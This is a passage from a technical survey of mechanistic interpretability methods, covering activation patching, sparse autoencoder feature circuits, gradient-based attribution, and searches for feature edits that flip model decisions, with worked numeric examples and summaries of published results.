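A patch can only reveal features whose values differ between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of two prompts whose answers are Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but misses any part that represents the answer as a political leader, because that part behaves the same way on both prompts. Patching therefore explains why the model gave one answer rather than another for a particular change of input. With "The girl near the teacher" as the donor, the same procedure would pick out features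 related to gender, and the verb would presumably stay the same.

Ablation can be seen as patching with a fixed value in place of a donor. The choice of value can change which features look important, as an invented example shows. Suppose three features affect m. On the original sentence, a "singular subject" feature has the value 3, a "plural subject" feature 0, and a general "noun phrase" feature 5. On the donor, the values are 0, 4 and 5. Each unit of the three features changes m by −1, +1 and −0.8 respectively. Over general text, their mean values are 0.4, 0.2 and 1. Replacing one feature value at a time gives these changes in m:

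| Source of the new value | Singular subject | Plural subject | Noun phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +3.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| Mean over general text | +2.6 | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| Mean over the two sentences | +1.5 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Donor | +3.0 | +4.0 | 0 |

Zero ablation ranks the noun phrase feature first and misses the plural feature, which is already inactive on the original input. Copying values from the donor ranks the plural feature first and shows no effect for the noun phrase feature. Both rankings are correct, since the two methods measure different things. The noun phrase feature pushes the model towards "has", but it doesn't explain why singular and plural subjects get different verbs.

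Research on larger components, such as attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), has mostly moved away from setting them to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends replacing their values with means or with values from other inputs, because this removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, a mean over agreement sentences leaves the model's general grammar intact. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation was more disruptive than mean ablation, so more components had to be kept to preserve the model's performance. Setting an irrelevant component to zero can disturb relevant components later in the model.

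This objection is weaker for SAE features, whose most common value is zero. Older evidence also suggests that the best baseline depends on the network. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing units did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. For a counterfactual explanation, the better argument for using a donor input is that the edit can be described as a change to the input, such as "if the subject had been plural". A feature's mean value may not correspond to any such description.

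### Estimating thousands of effects at once

The indirect effect of a feature is the change in m when that feature alone takes its donor value:

IE_j = m(original, with z_j set to z_j(donor)) − m(original)

A feature's indirect effect measures how much of the effect of changing the input can pass through that feature alone. Because features can substitute for one another or work only in combination, their indirect effects needn't add up to the effect of patching them all together.

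Measuring an indirect effect takes one run of the model. With features at many layers and tokens, this quickly adds up to thousands of runs per pair. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effects from gradients, using the small-step approximation from the previous section:

IE_j ≈ (∂m/∂z_j) · [z_j(donor) − z_j(original)]

Since raising z_j moves the activation along d_j, the slope of m with respect to z_j is

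∂m/∂z_j = ∇_h m · d_j

where ∇_h m lists the sensitivity of m to each number in the activation. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives this list for every layer. Two forward runs and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the indirect effects of all features, a method known as attribution patching.

The program has to treat the error as a constant when it calculates the slopes, as a detail in the 2024 version of Marks and colleagues' paper shows. This is easy to get wrong because a program would naturally compute the error as e = h − ĥ and let it change with z_j. Raising z_j then raises the reconstruction and lowers the error by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change and every feature's slope comes out as zero.

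The estimate assumes that the slope at the original value holds all the way to the donor's value. Suppose instead that m depends on a feature as z², with an original value of 0 and a donor value of 4. The true effect is 16, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the slope at several points along the way:

IE_j ≈ [z_j(donor) − z_j(original)] · (1/N) Σ_{k=1..N} ∂m/∂z_j at z_j(original) + (k/N)[z_j(donor) − z_j(original)]

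With N = 10, this gives 17.6 in the example, and more points bring it closer to 16. The amount of computation grows with N and with the number of successive layers, because a feature and another feature that depends on it need separate passes. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most features but too low in the earliest parts of the network, so they used integrated gradients with ten points.

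Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested gradient estimates on four combinations of model and SAE. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91–97% of cases. A linear regression of the output on the feature's value was right in only 17–35%, partly because it used only the last token and so predicted no change for a feature active only on earlier tokens.

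Guo and colleagues also argue more generally against choosing features by correlation. Two models could give identical outputs on every observed activation and still respond differently to an edit that moves the activation in a new direction. In their tests, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the activations in a group could differ along at most ten independent directions. A feature's decoder direction lay almost entirely outside these, so observed values alone couldn't determine the effect of the edit, but the model's gradient could. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature that one correlational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact, but the sign predictions cover many features.

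### Changing one name into another

Cunningham and colleagues applied feature-level patching to indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. The donor was the same prompt with "Bob" replaced by another name, such as "Vanessa". They patched features at every token in layer 11 of Pythia-410M and measured the KL divergence between the model's patched predictions and its predictions on the donor. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it is stricter than checking whether the top name has changed.

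They used an automated search to rank features for patching by their average contribution over 50 examples. They compared the result with patching along principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. SAE features needed fewer patches and smaller edits to come equally close to the donor's predictions. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. However, the sparser dictionaries couldn't get as close to the donor's predictions even with many patches, because they reconstructed activations less accurately.

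This is good evidence that sparsity concentrates the information that distinguishes two names in fewer coordinates. It is less informative about explanations of a single sentence, because the ranking is an average over the task, and a small set of features that brings the predictions closer to the donor's isn't necessarily the smallest set that changes the name.

An informal experiment on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, tested a minimal patch called a "sparse interchange intervention". The patch makes only two changes, both at one token: it sets the original sentence's strongest feature to its value in the donor sentence, and it adds the donor's strongest feature. The original sentence was "John and Mary were at the restaurant. John gave a glass of water to", and the donor had "Max" instead of "Mary". Applying the patch at layer 1 to the token "Mary" changed the model's top prediction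 from "Mary", at 74% probability, to "Max", at 73%.

At the last layer, the same swap at the same token made "John" the most likely answer. A swap at the final word, "to", lowered the probability of "Mary" to about 20%, but "Mary" remained the most likely answer. Getting "Max" at either position required raising the donor feature well above its normal range. This is probably because earlier layers had already copied information about the name to other positions, so a change at one token came too late or covered too few positions. The experiment used a single pair of sentences and decoded the edited code without restoring the reconstruction error, so that error also affects the percentages. Still, it shows that a patch using the right feature may fail because it was applied in the wrong place.

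### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues used SAEs throughout the network so that they didn't have to guess the right layer. They looked for a feature circuit, which is a set of features at particular tokens and layers, and the connections between them, that accounts for a given behaviour. They kept every feature whose estimated indirect effect, averaged over many pairs of inputs, exceeded a threshold, and they included the reconstruction errors in the calculation as separate units. The inputs in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The pairs covered four constructions, from "The parents" to sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb.

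They judged a circuit C by its faithfulness,

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(C) is the average preference for the correct verb when everything outside the circuit takes its mean value, m(M) is the whole model's preference, and m(∅) is the preference when everything takes its mean value. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's preference, and a score of 0 means it does no better than setting everything to its mean.

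Feature circuits reached a faithfulness above one half with about 100 units in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 units, respectively, to explain half of the behaviour. Removing a few units from the feature circuits destroyed the models' performance, while doing the same damage with neurons required removing hundreds or thousands.

The comparison somewhat favors the features, because each error unit is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and report that removing the residual stream's error units severely reduced what the circuits could do. They also evaluated only the later two thirds of each circuit, because early features tend to respond to specific words, and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit.

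The circuits small enough for people to read were much less complete. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the teacher sees", the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted contained 86 units in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both had a faithfulness of 0.21, so they accounted for only about a fifth of the models' preference, but they suggest a plausible mechanism. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and favour matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to that point. Gemma also has features that track the number of a noun phrase's main noun throughout the phrase.

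These results are averages over many sentences, like the name-swapping results. To explain the model's choice of verb in a particular sentence, we would still have to patch the number features in that sentence and check that the verb changes. That edit changes a few features and leaves the rest alone, whereas the faithfulness test mean-ablates everything else.

### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

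Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to change how a classifier generalises. They trained classifiers on top of both models to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifiers could rely on either gender or profession. On a balanced set with men and women in both professions, the output of the classifier built on Pythia matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time.

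Their method, SHIFT, finds the features with the largest effects on the classifier, has a person judge which are irrelevant to the task, and sets those to zero. The zero baseline is a consequence of the set-up, since each biography comes without a matching donor. In Pythia, the circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, mostly because they related to gender. In Gemma, they removed 43 of 46. An optional last step retrains the classifier on the same biased data with the features still removed. The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, both overall and for the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession:

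| Classifier | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

Removing the same number of random features made almost no difference. Removing the neurons most responsible for the gender cue worked less well than SHIFT, even though the researchers chose those neurons using the balanced data. This was because the neurons also carried information about profession. The result suggests that the features separated gender from profession better than neurons did, at least in this task.

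*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too easy to show the value of SAEs. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training a classifier on an early layer of Pythia gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On the later layer that SHIFT used, deletion gave 86.5%. The paper also reports that most of SHIFT's benefit came from features that respond to individual words. Removing only ten features right after the embedding, where the model first turns each word into a vector, gave 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 58.5% for removing the 45 features from the rest of the network.

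A reply to the post conceded that word deletion matches SHIFT on this task, but noted that SHIFT could reveal a misleading cue nobody had thought of, while deletion requires knowing what to delete. The experiment didn't test this advantage, since everyone knew that gender was the cue. Deletion is still a useful check on the explanation. Removing "she" from a biography is an ordinary edit to the input, and it supports the same conclusion as removing the gender features, that the classifier relied on words that reveal gender. The case for SAEs would be stronger if their features identified a cue that a simple list of words would miss.

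Shan and Mueller, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, looked at whether such edits remove too much. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating features chosen by estimated effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, while the model could still recognise the demographic associations of names. Bias in Bios leaves this question open because classifying professions doesn't require information about gender.

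### Tracing how features affect one another

If a feature controls the verb, we can also ask what activated that feature. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for finding, displaying and editing feature circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-2B continues "The keys on the cabinet", and the circuit includes a feature that appears to be active at the ends of plural subjects.

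The library uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of an MLP from its input. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) Because a transcoder stands in for a step of the computation, it can connect features before that step to features after it. If one also freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations at their values for the current prompt, the input to each feature becomes a linear function of the earlier features. The direct effect of one feature on another, which excludes any route through other features, can then be calculated exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the library, describes the calculation for a source feature as

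direct effect = z_j d_j · (gradient of the target at the place where feature j writes)

The formula uses the whole value z_j rather than its difference from the donor's value, so it implicitly compares the feature with zero. Even if a user traces the difference between two outputs, such as "are" and "is", the graph will still include features that any similar sentence would activate. Finding out which of these features depend on whether the subject is singular or plural requires a second prompt.

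The best-known example from Hanna and colleagues reproduces an earlier result from Anthropic. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-2-2B's most likely answer is "Austin", with a probability of 0.44. The circuit contains features for Texas, and a similar prompt about Oakland activates features for California. When the researchers pushed the Texas features down and the California features up, the top answer became "Sacramento", with a probability of 0.30. This suggests that the model identifies the state as a step toward naming the capital.

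The edit was much stronger than copying values from a donor. It multiplied the Texas features' values by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, an output flip at ordinary values, such as those from the Oakland prompt, would be better evidence of the features' normal role. Hanna and colleagues warn that freezing attention patterns hides how features influence attention, and that large transcoder errors can leave important mechanisms out of the graph.

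An informal replication of Marks and colleagues' method on GPT-2 small had a negative result. For five prompts, including "Copyright (C" and "Make America Great", the replicators found the feature with the largest estimated effect on the next token and traced which earlier features contributed to it. Only two of the five top features clearly matched the model's prediction, one promoting a closing parenthesis and the other the word "question". The earlier features that contributed most to those two didn't explain either prediction. One seemed to concern casual exclamations, and the others had no clear meaning. The replicators concluded that SAEs trained separately on each layer don't combine into full explanations, and that dictionaries spanning several layers are probably necessary.

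Five prompts are too few to settle this, but the result helps balance examples that researchers chose because they worked. The result may also reflect the lack of a donor. The method compared each feature with zero, so features common to many sentences could rank highly. Comparing "Copyright (C" with a version without the opening parenthesis would have cancelled many of these features, but it would not have made the meanings of the remaining ones clearer.

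### What else differs between the two inputs

A donor helps only if it differs from the original in the concept under study and in little else. Many researchers have instead looked for "reasoning features" by comparing a large collection of worked solutions with one of ordinary web text. These collections also differ in vocabulary, tone and subject. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a comparison finds.

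They took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words or phrases that activate it most strongly into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% of the features showed large effects.

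For up to 20 of the remaining features in each combination, a language model proposed what the feature was detecting and wrote counterexamples, which were either non-reasoning texts that strongly activated the feature or paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but barely activated it. None of the 248 features tested met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

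Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose an activation consists of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a varied component that represents the reasoning and spreads over many directions:

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the cue's direction, and g is a random vector of average squared length 1 spread evenly over n other directions. If the dictionary contains all these directions and they are at right angles to each other, minimising the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute feature values shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. Each coordinate of the varied component has a typical size of b/√n, so it falls below λ/2 when n is large.

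For example, let a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and n = 100. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The coordinates of the varied component have a typical size of 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.2, and their bound implies that at most about 5% of that component's squared length remains on average. The feature values therefore mostly reflect the cue, even though the cue and the reasoning were equally large in the activation. The model is deliberately simple: reasoning has no preferred direction in it, and it doesn't describe how a real dictionary is learned.

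The results undermine the inference from "this feature differs between reasoning and other text" to "this feature represents reasoning". They don't show that language models lack internal representations of reasoning. As Ma and colleagues note, reasoning may involve many features together, or a feature may combine a cue with something deeper. Their test is also demanding, because a language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature. Features for other broad concepts might fail it too.

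Patching can have the same problem. If the original is a worked solution and the donor is a web page, copying features will transfer differences in style along with any difference in reasoning, so either could explain a flip. A better pair would have the same opening phrases, length and topic, and differ only in whether the conclusion follows from the steps.

Even "boy" and "boys" differ in spelling as well as in grammatical number. Pairs such as "child" and "children" can show whether a feature depends on the final "s". "The boy near the teachers" is a useful control donor because it contains a plural noun but still needs "has". A feature that tracks the subject's number should keep its value at the position where the model predicts the verb, while one that responds to any recent plural will change. Patching from this donor should leave the verb as "has". If it produces "have", the patched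 features carry something other than the subject's number.

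## Searching the dictionary for an edit that flips a decision

Clamping and patching require someone to choose the features first. A program can instead search the whole dictionary for a small set of changes to feature values that flips the output. This applies the search of Wachter and colleagues to feature values instead of incomes and exam scores. Someone still has to define "small", and the program has to find a good edit among far more combinations than it could try.

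### Fewest changes or smallest changes

As before, h is the activation, z its feature values, D the decoder directions and g the layers after the SAE. The search looks for new feature values z′ that

minimise cost(z, z′)

subject to g(h + D(z′ − z)) = y′ and l_k ≤ z′_k ≤ u_k for every feature k

Here y′ is the desired output, and l_k and u_k are feature k's lowest and highest values on a reference data set. For an encoder with no negative outputs, l_k is usually zero. The edit is the error-preserving one.

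The size of an edit can be measured by counting the features that change, or by dividing each feature's change by that feature's usual spread and adding up the results. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) mentions limits of both kinds. An edit to one feature is easier to describe than an edit to three. But raising one feature from zero to its highest recorded value may produce a much stranger activation than changing three features slightly, so the two measures can lead to different explanations.

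In the example from the section on clamping, the feature values are z1 = 2 and z2 = 1, the score is 2.3, and any score above zero means "yes". Each unit of feature 1 adds w · d1 = 1 to the score, and each unit of feature 2 adds w · d2 = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Suppose feature 1 ranges from 0 to 4 on real inputs and feature 2 from 0 to 3.

To bring the score to zero, feature 1 would have to change by −2.3, but it can fall only by 2. Feature 2 would have to rise by 11.5, but it can rise only by 2. No single edit within the observed ranges flips the answer, but changing both features does:

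| Edit | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 |
| Lower z1 from 2 to 0 | 0.3 |
| Raise z2 from 1 to 3 | 1.9 |
| Both | −0.1 |

An edit must therefore change at least two features to flip this decision. The smallest two-feature edit that does so raises z2 to just above 2.5. Neither change is enough without the other, so it would be wrong to say the answer depended on only one of the features.

The search can go wrong if it decodes the new feature values and discards the reconstruction error. Setting z1 to 0 would then give a score of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the program would wrongly report that removing feature 1 alone flips the answer. The score is missing the 0.5 contributed by the reconstruction error, which the edit should leave unchanged.

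### Why a program can't try everything

Some of the image experiments below use a public dictionary of 6,144 features, which is small compared with the millions in the largest SAEs. It still contains about 19 million pairs and 39 billion triples. At a thousand model runs per second, testing every pair on one input would take about five hours and testing every triple would take more than a year, even with only one new value to try per feature.

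Restricting the candidates makes the search much smaller. If 30 features are active on an input and the search may only switch features off, there are only 435 pairs and 4,060 triples to try. However, this restriction rules out any edit that adds something absent from the input, such as a plural subject. Using a donor input is a compromise that lets the search draw on features active on either input.

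*SAGE* (2024), a method for testing large SAEs, describes finding the best sparse edit as NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently as the number of features grows. In its version of the search, the edit should bring one prompt's activation as close as possible to another's. Each exchanged feature contributes a fixed vector, so the program has to find vectors that add up to the difference between the activations. The argument for NP-completeness relies on the Subset Sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total.

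Flipping a decision can be much easier than matching an activation. If the score is a weighted sum, as in the small example, each feature can move it by a fixed maximum amount, regardless of the other features' values. Changing the features in order of this amount, largest first, until the score crosses zero flips the decision with the fewest changes. The search is harder in a real model because the nonlinear layers after the edit make the effect of one feature depend on the values of the others.

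### Greedy search

Greedy search applies the sorting idea to a nonlinear model. It tries each candidate alone and keeps the one that moves the output furthest towards y′. It then repeats this with the remaining candidates, keeping the earlier changes in place, until the decision flips. With 1,000 candidates and five changes, this takes about 5,000 runs of the model. In the small example, it first lowers z1, because the resulting score of 0.3 is closer to a flip than 1.9, and then raises z2.

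In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) use a greedy search for the fewest feature edits that flip a prediction. They compare ordinary language models that have SAEs with models they trained to use sparse features from the start. In the models trained this way, a bottleneck before each MLP lets only a few features through, and these are the MLP's only input, so editing one of them always changes that input. These models did better than the SAEs in tests of fine-grained interventions, but they cost an estimated 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model of similar ability, which makes them an unlikely choice for explaining a model that already exists.

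Makelov and colleagues use a greedy search that takes less computation but needs a donor. At each step, it exchanges the features that bring the original activation closest to the donor's, and it stops after a fixed number of exchanges. It can calculate these distances from the decoder directions without running the model. But the largest difference between two activations may have little to do with the answer, in which case its first exchanges will involve irrelevant features. Makelov and colleagues judge the result by comparing its effect on the model's behaviour with that of copying the donor's whole activation.

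Greedy search can fail when features substitute for one another. Suppose the score is the larger of z_a and z_b, minus 1, and both features have the value 2. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, while removing both lowers it to −1. Since neither removal helps alone, a greedy search would skip both features and perhaps settle on a longer edit of other features. Language models seem to contain such cases, since Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had to push down three features together to get recipes full of placeholders.

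The search may also keep an early change that later ones have made unnecessary. A final pass can catch this by restoring each edited feature to its original value in turn and checking whether the decision still flips.

### Screening by gradient and by regression

The gradient method from the section on patching can shorten the list of candidates. Here it uses the distance from each feature's current value to its limit instead of the difference from a donor. The program then needs to run the model only on the features with the largest predicted effects.

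Such predictions work well within a feature's observed range. When Guo and colleagues pushed activations a short way along feature directions, the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was 1.00 in all four model and SAE combinations. When the push equaled the feature's largest observed value, the prediction still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that distance, most predictions were off by more than half. Keeping feature values in their observed range therefore makes the edit more realistic and the screening more accurate.

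An alternative that seems to take less computation is to collect many inputs, fit a linear regression of the output on each feature's value, and search the features with the largest coefficients. Guo and colleagues found that these coefficients often get the sign of an ablation's effect wrong, and that their size is even less reliable. Among features chosen for their large coefficients, the typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small push, depending on the model.

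They also compared ways of picking the most effective feature from a shortlist, across 28 combinations of model and task. Picking by gradient found the most effective feature in 16 cases, by regression coefficient in one, and by the importance score that had produced the shortlist in three. Each push was as large as the feature's highest observed value.

An example from the same paper shows that a coefficient can be large even when the effect is zero. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value, and the model's output depends only on the second. A regression on the first coordinate alone gives a slope of 1 because the output rises with it, but editing that coordinate changes nothing. The same error can arise when SAE features often occur together, or when a feature at one token merely accompanies the important feature at another.

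### Leaving the choice to an optimiser

Instead of adding features one at a time, an optimiser can adjust all of them at once. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) gives a general form of this search: minimise the loss for the wanted output plus λ times one or more penalties, over either the inputs or a latent code. For SAE features, a natural version is

min over z′:  loss(g(h + D(z′ − z)), y′) + λ Σ_k |z′_k − z_k| / s_k

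where s_k is the usual spread of feature k. After each step, the program moves any value outside its observed range back to the nearest limit. The penalty has the same form as the default distance of Wachter and colleagues, so it too favours edits to few features.

The search needs both the penalty and the limits. A dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, and these directions normally span the whole space. If feature values could change freely, the search could reach any activation, including those that correspond to adversarial perturbations. It would then be an ordinary adversarial attack in different coordinates, and the feature labels would add nothing.

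*TimeSAE* (2026), a method for explaining models of time series, keeps the edit short by first selecting a few influential features. It runs gradient descent on those alone until the output is close enough to the target, then decodes the result. The outcome therefore depends on which features it selects. If it picked only feature 1 in the small example, gradient descent would push z1 below −0.3 to flip the decision, since the algorithm sets no limits on feature values. With a lower limit of zero, it would stop at a score of 0.3 without flipping the decision. That failure would show that the selected features can't explain the decision by themselves.

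In *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation*, Carlyn and colleagues (2026) search the latent code of an image autoencoder instead of SAE features. They use an SAE only in an optional loss that favours edits that change few visual traits. The search has two stages. The first runs up to 25 gradient steps, stopping early if the prediction flips, and sums the gradients to find the region that matters most. The second starts again, changes only that region, and runs until the classifier predicts the target class, for at most 500 steps.

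They tested the method on two collections of celebrity photographs, with and without the SAE loss. The table gives the share of images that flipped and a score called COUT, which is high when the few most altered pixels are enough to move the classifier from the old class to the new one:

| Task | COUT without SAE | COUT with SAE | Flips without SAE | Flips with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 0.70 | 0.76 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
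| CelebA, age | 0.75 | 0.82 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 0.79 | 0.88 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 0.64 | 0.62 | 99.9% | 97.7% |

The SAE loss improved COUT on three of the four tasks with almost no drop in the flip rate, but made both measures worse on the fourth. An earlier method that also confines changes to a region, but uses no SAE, still scored higher on two of the tasks. Restricting changes to a region may matter more than using the SAE. On 100 images from a task with zebras and sorrel horses, adding the restriction raised COUT from 0.56 to 0.81.

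COUT also measures the wrong kind of sparsity here. It rewards changing few pixels, but an edit to one concept, such as the lighting, can alter every pixel. These results therefore support the SAE loss for making tidier images, but don't establish that the edits changed fewer concepts.

### How much suppression a class can withstand

When the feature is already known, the search reduces to finding a single number. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, measures how strongly one must suppress a class's dominant feature before the class loses its support. The method edits the weights of an image classifier's last layer and leaves the activation alone. If w_ij is the weight from coordinate j of the activation to class i, and c_j is coordinate j of the feature's decoder direction, the new weight is

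w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

The critical suppression threshold is the smallest α at which the class's logit, leaving out its constant term, reaches zero. As long as no weight has reached zero, the logit falls in a straight line, so

α_crit ≈ Σ_j w_ij h_j / Σ_j |c_j| w_ij h_j

The numerator is the original logit and the denominator is the rate at which suppression lowers it. Flovik also finds the exact threshold numerically by increasing α until the logit changes sign.

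In a ResNet-18 classifier with ten classes, suppressing the dominant "church" feature cut accuracy on churches almost to zero and had little effect on the other classes. The original classifier assigned the label "church" to a picture containing both a church and a golf ball. Either suppressing the church feature or strengthening the golf ball feature changed the label to "golf ball".

The decision flips when another class's logit becomes larger, not when the original class's logit reaches zero, so Flovik also recorded the α at which accuracy on each class falls to 50%. For ResNet-18, this point agreed fairly well with both versions of the threshold. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, accuracy fell to 50% well before the logit reached zero. The straight-line estimate was also poor, because the condition it relies on did not hold for most samples.

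The small example shows another difference between this threshold and a change in feature value. Feature 1 writes only to the first coordinate, so the denominator is 2.6 and the threshold is 2.3 / 2.6, or about 0.88. Removing feature 1 completely leaves the score at 0.3, but the method still finds a point where the score reaches zero, because the weight edit also shrinks the 0.6 that feature 2 contributes to the first coordinate. The method measures how much the class relies on the coordinates a feature writes to, regardless of which features supply their values.

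Flovik's experiments also include a "tower" feature that is active on both churches and some old petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but barely affected churches, probably because churches have other recognisable features such as stained glass. A search limited to one feature would find no edit that flips the decision for many of the church pictures, even though the classifier may use the tower in all of them.

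### From a dictionary direction to a verified flip

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, combine several of these ideas in a method called DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders). Like StylEx, it produces an edited image. For one image and one feature, it works as follows:

1. A frozen encoder computes the image's activation h. For photographs this is the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.
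2. A dictionary for that encoder gives the feature values.
3. A linear approximation of the classifier, P(h) = w · h + b, determines whether to raise or lower the feature.
4. The program moves the feature to the highest or lowest value it reached on a validation set, and adds the difference to h along the feature's direction.
5. A diffusion decoder, a generator that builds an image by removing noise step by step, renders the edited activation. It also receives a code for details of the original that h doesn't determine, such as pose and texture.
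6. The original classifier labels the new image.
7. The encoder processes the new image, and the program checks that the feature moved in the intended direction.

None of these steps needs a gradient. The closed-form calculation that makes the search fast is the step that would bring the approximate classifier exactly to its boundary:

δ*_k = −P(h) / (w · d_k)

If the distance from the feature's value to its limit is at least |δ*_k|, the edit changes the sign of P. Bender and colleagues call this a latent flip. In the small example, feature 1 was ruled out because its δ* was −2.3 and only 2 units were available.

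The workshop paper *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) used different step sizes. One option reversed the sign of a component's value, and another moved the value far enough to reverse the classifier's score. In the small example, these would set z1 to −2 and −2.6. Both flip the decision, but an encoder that ends in ReLU can't produce negative values. This mattered less in the workshop paper because its dictionaries included no SAE and their components could be negative. The later rule, which stops at the observed limits, suits SAE features much better.

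The rule always moves a feature to its limit, even if a smaller step would flip the decision, so DiDAE does not minimise the size of its edits. A single unusual image in the validation set can also widen a feature's range. Bender and colleagues point out that the edited activation as a whole may fall outside the range of the data, even though the edited value stays within it.

Changing one feature within its range often isn't enough to flip the decision, so DiDAE also allows pair edits, which lower one feature to its minimum and raise another to its maximum in a single step. A pair edit brought the small example to −0.1. Pair edits can also be easier to interpret, because replacing the rocks behind a lizard with grass is a more natural change than removing the rocks and leaving nothing.

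### Speed, Gain and the dictionary behind each result

Bender and colleagues tested how useful the counterfactuals were for repairing classifiers that rely on a misleading cue. A teacher, usually a second classifier trained without the misleading cue, inspects each image that flipped the original classifier. If the edit changed only the cue, the image joins the training data with its old label, and the classifier trains on the enlarged set. Gain is the percentage of the remaining error that this removes:

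Gain = 100 · (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Accuracy here is the average over groups, with one group for each combination of class and cue.

The main comparison used three tasks. In Square, the classifier should classify a small square by its brightness but can use the brightness of the background instead. In CelebA-Blond, it should recognise blond hair but can use the person's sex. In Camelyon17, it should detect tumours in tissue samples but can use differences between hospitals. SCE, the strongest rival method, follows gradients through a diffusion model for every image.

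| Task | DiDAE's dictionary | Images per second, DiDAE | Images per second, SCE | Gain, DiDAE | Gain, SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Supervised | 47.8 | 0.02 | 77.0 | 90.6 |
| CelebA-Blond | Supervised | 14.3 | 0.02 | 35.5 | 23.4 |
| Camelyon17 | SAE | 0.35 | 0.02 | 35.0 | 22.2 |

The first two rows are weak evidence about SAEs, because their dictionaries were built from labels. Bender and colleagues used orthogonal Procrustes, which finds perpendicular directions whose values best match annotated attributes. For CelebA-Blond, the two directions were blond hair and male, which are the concept and the cue in the task. The claim that DiDAE is up to 2,000 times faster than the best alternative is based on Square. On Square, a dictionary built without labels, from the directions of greatest variance, did almost as well, with a Gain of 78.2 compared with 79.2 in the same run, but it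 was not an SAE either.

Of the three tasks, only Camelyon17 used an SAE. The SAE had 1,024 features, and DiDAE edited the two with the largest weights in the approximate classifier. DiDAE's speed advantage over SCE shrank to 17 times, at least partly because the decoder produced larger images and took more steps. DiDAE's lead of 12.8 points in Gain is uncertain because its Gain varied by about 10 points between its four runs, and SCE had only one run.

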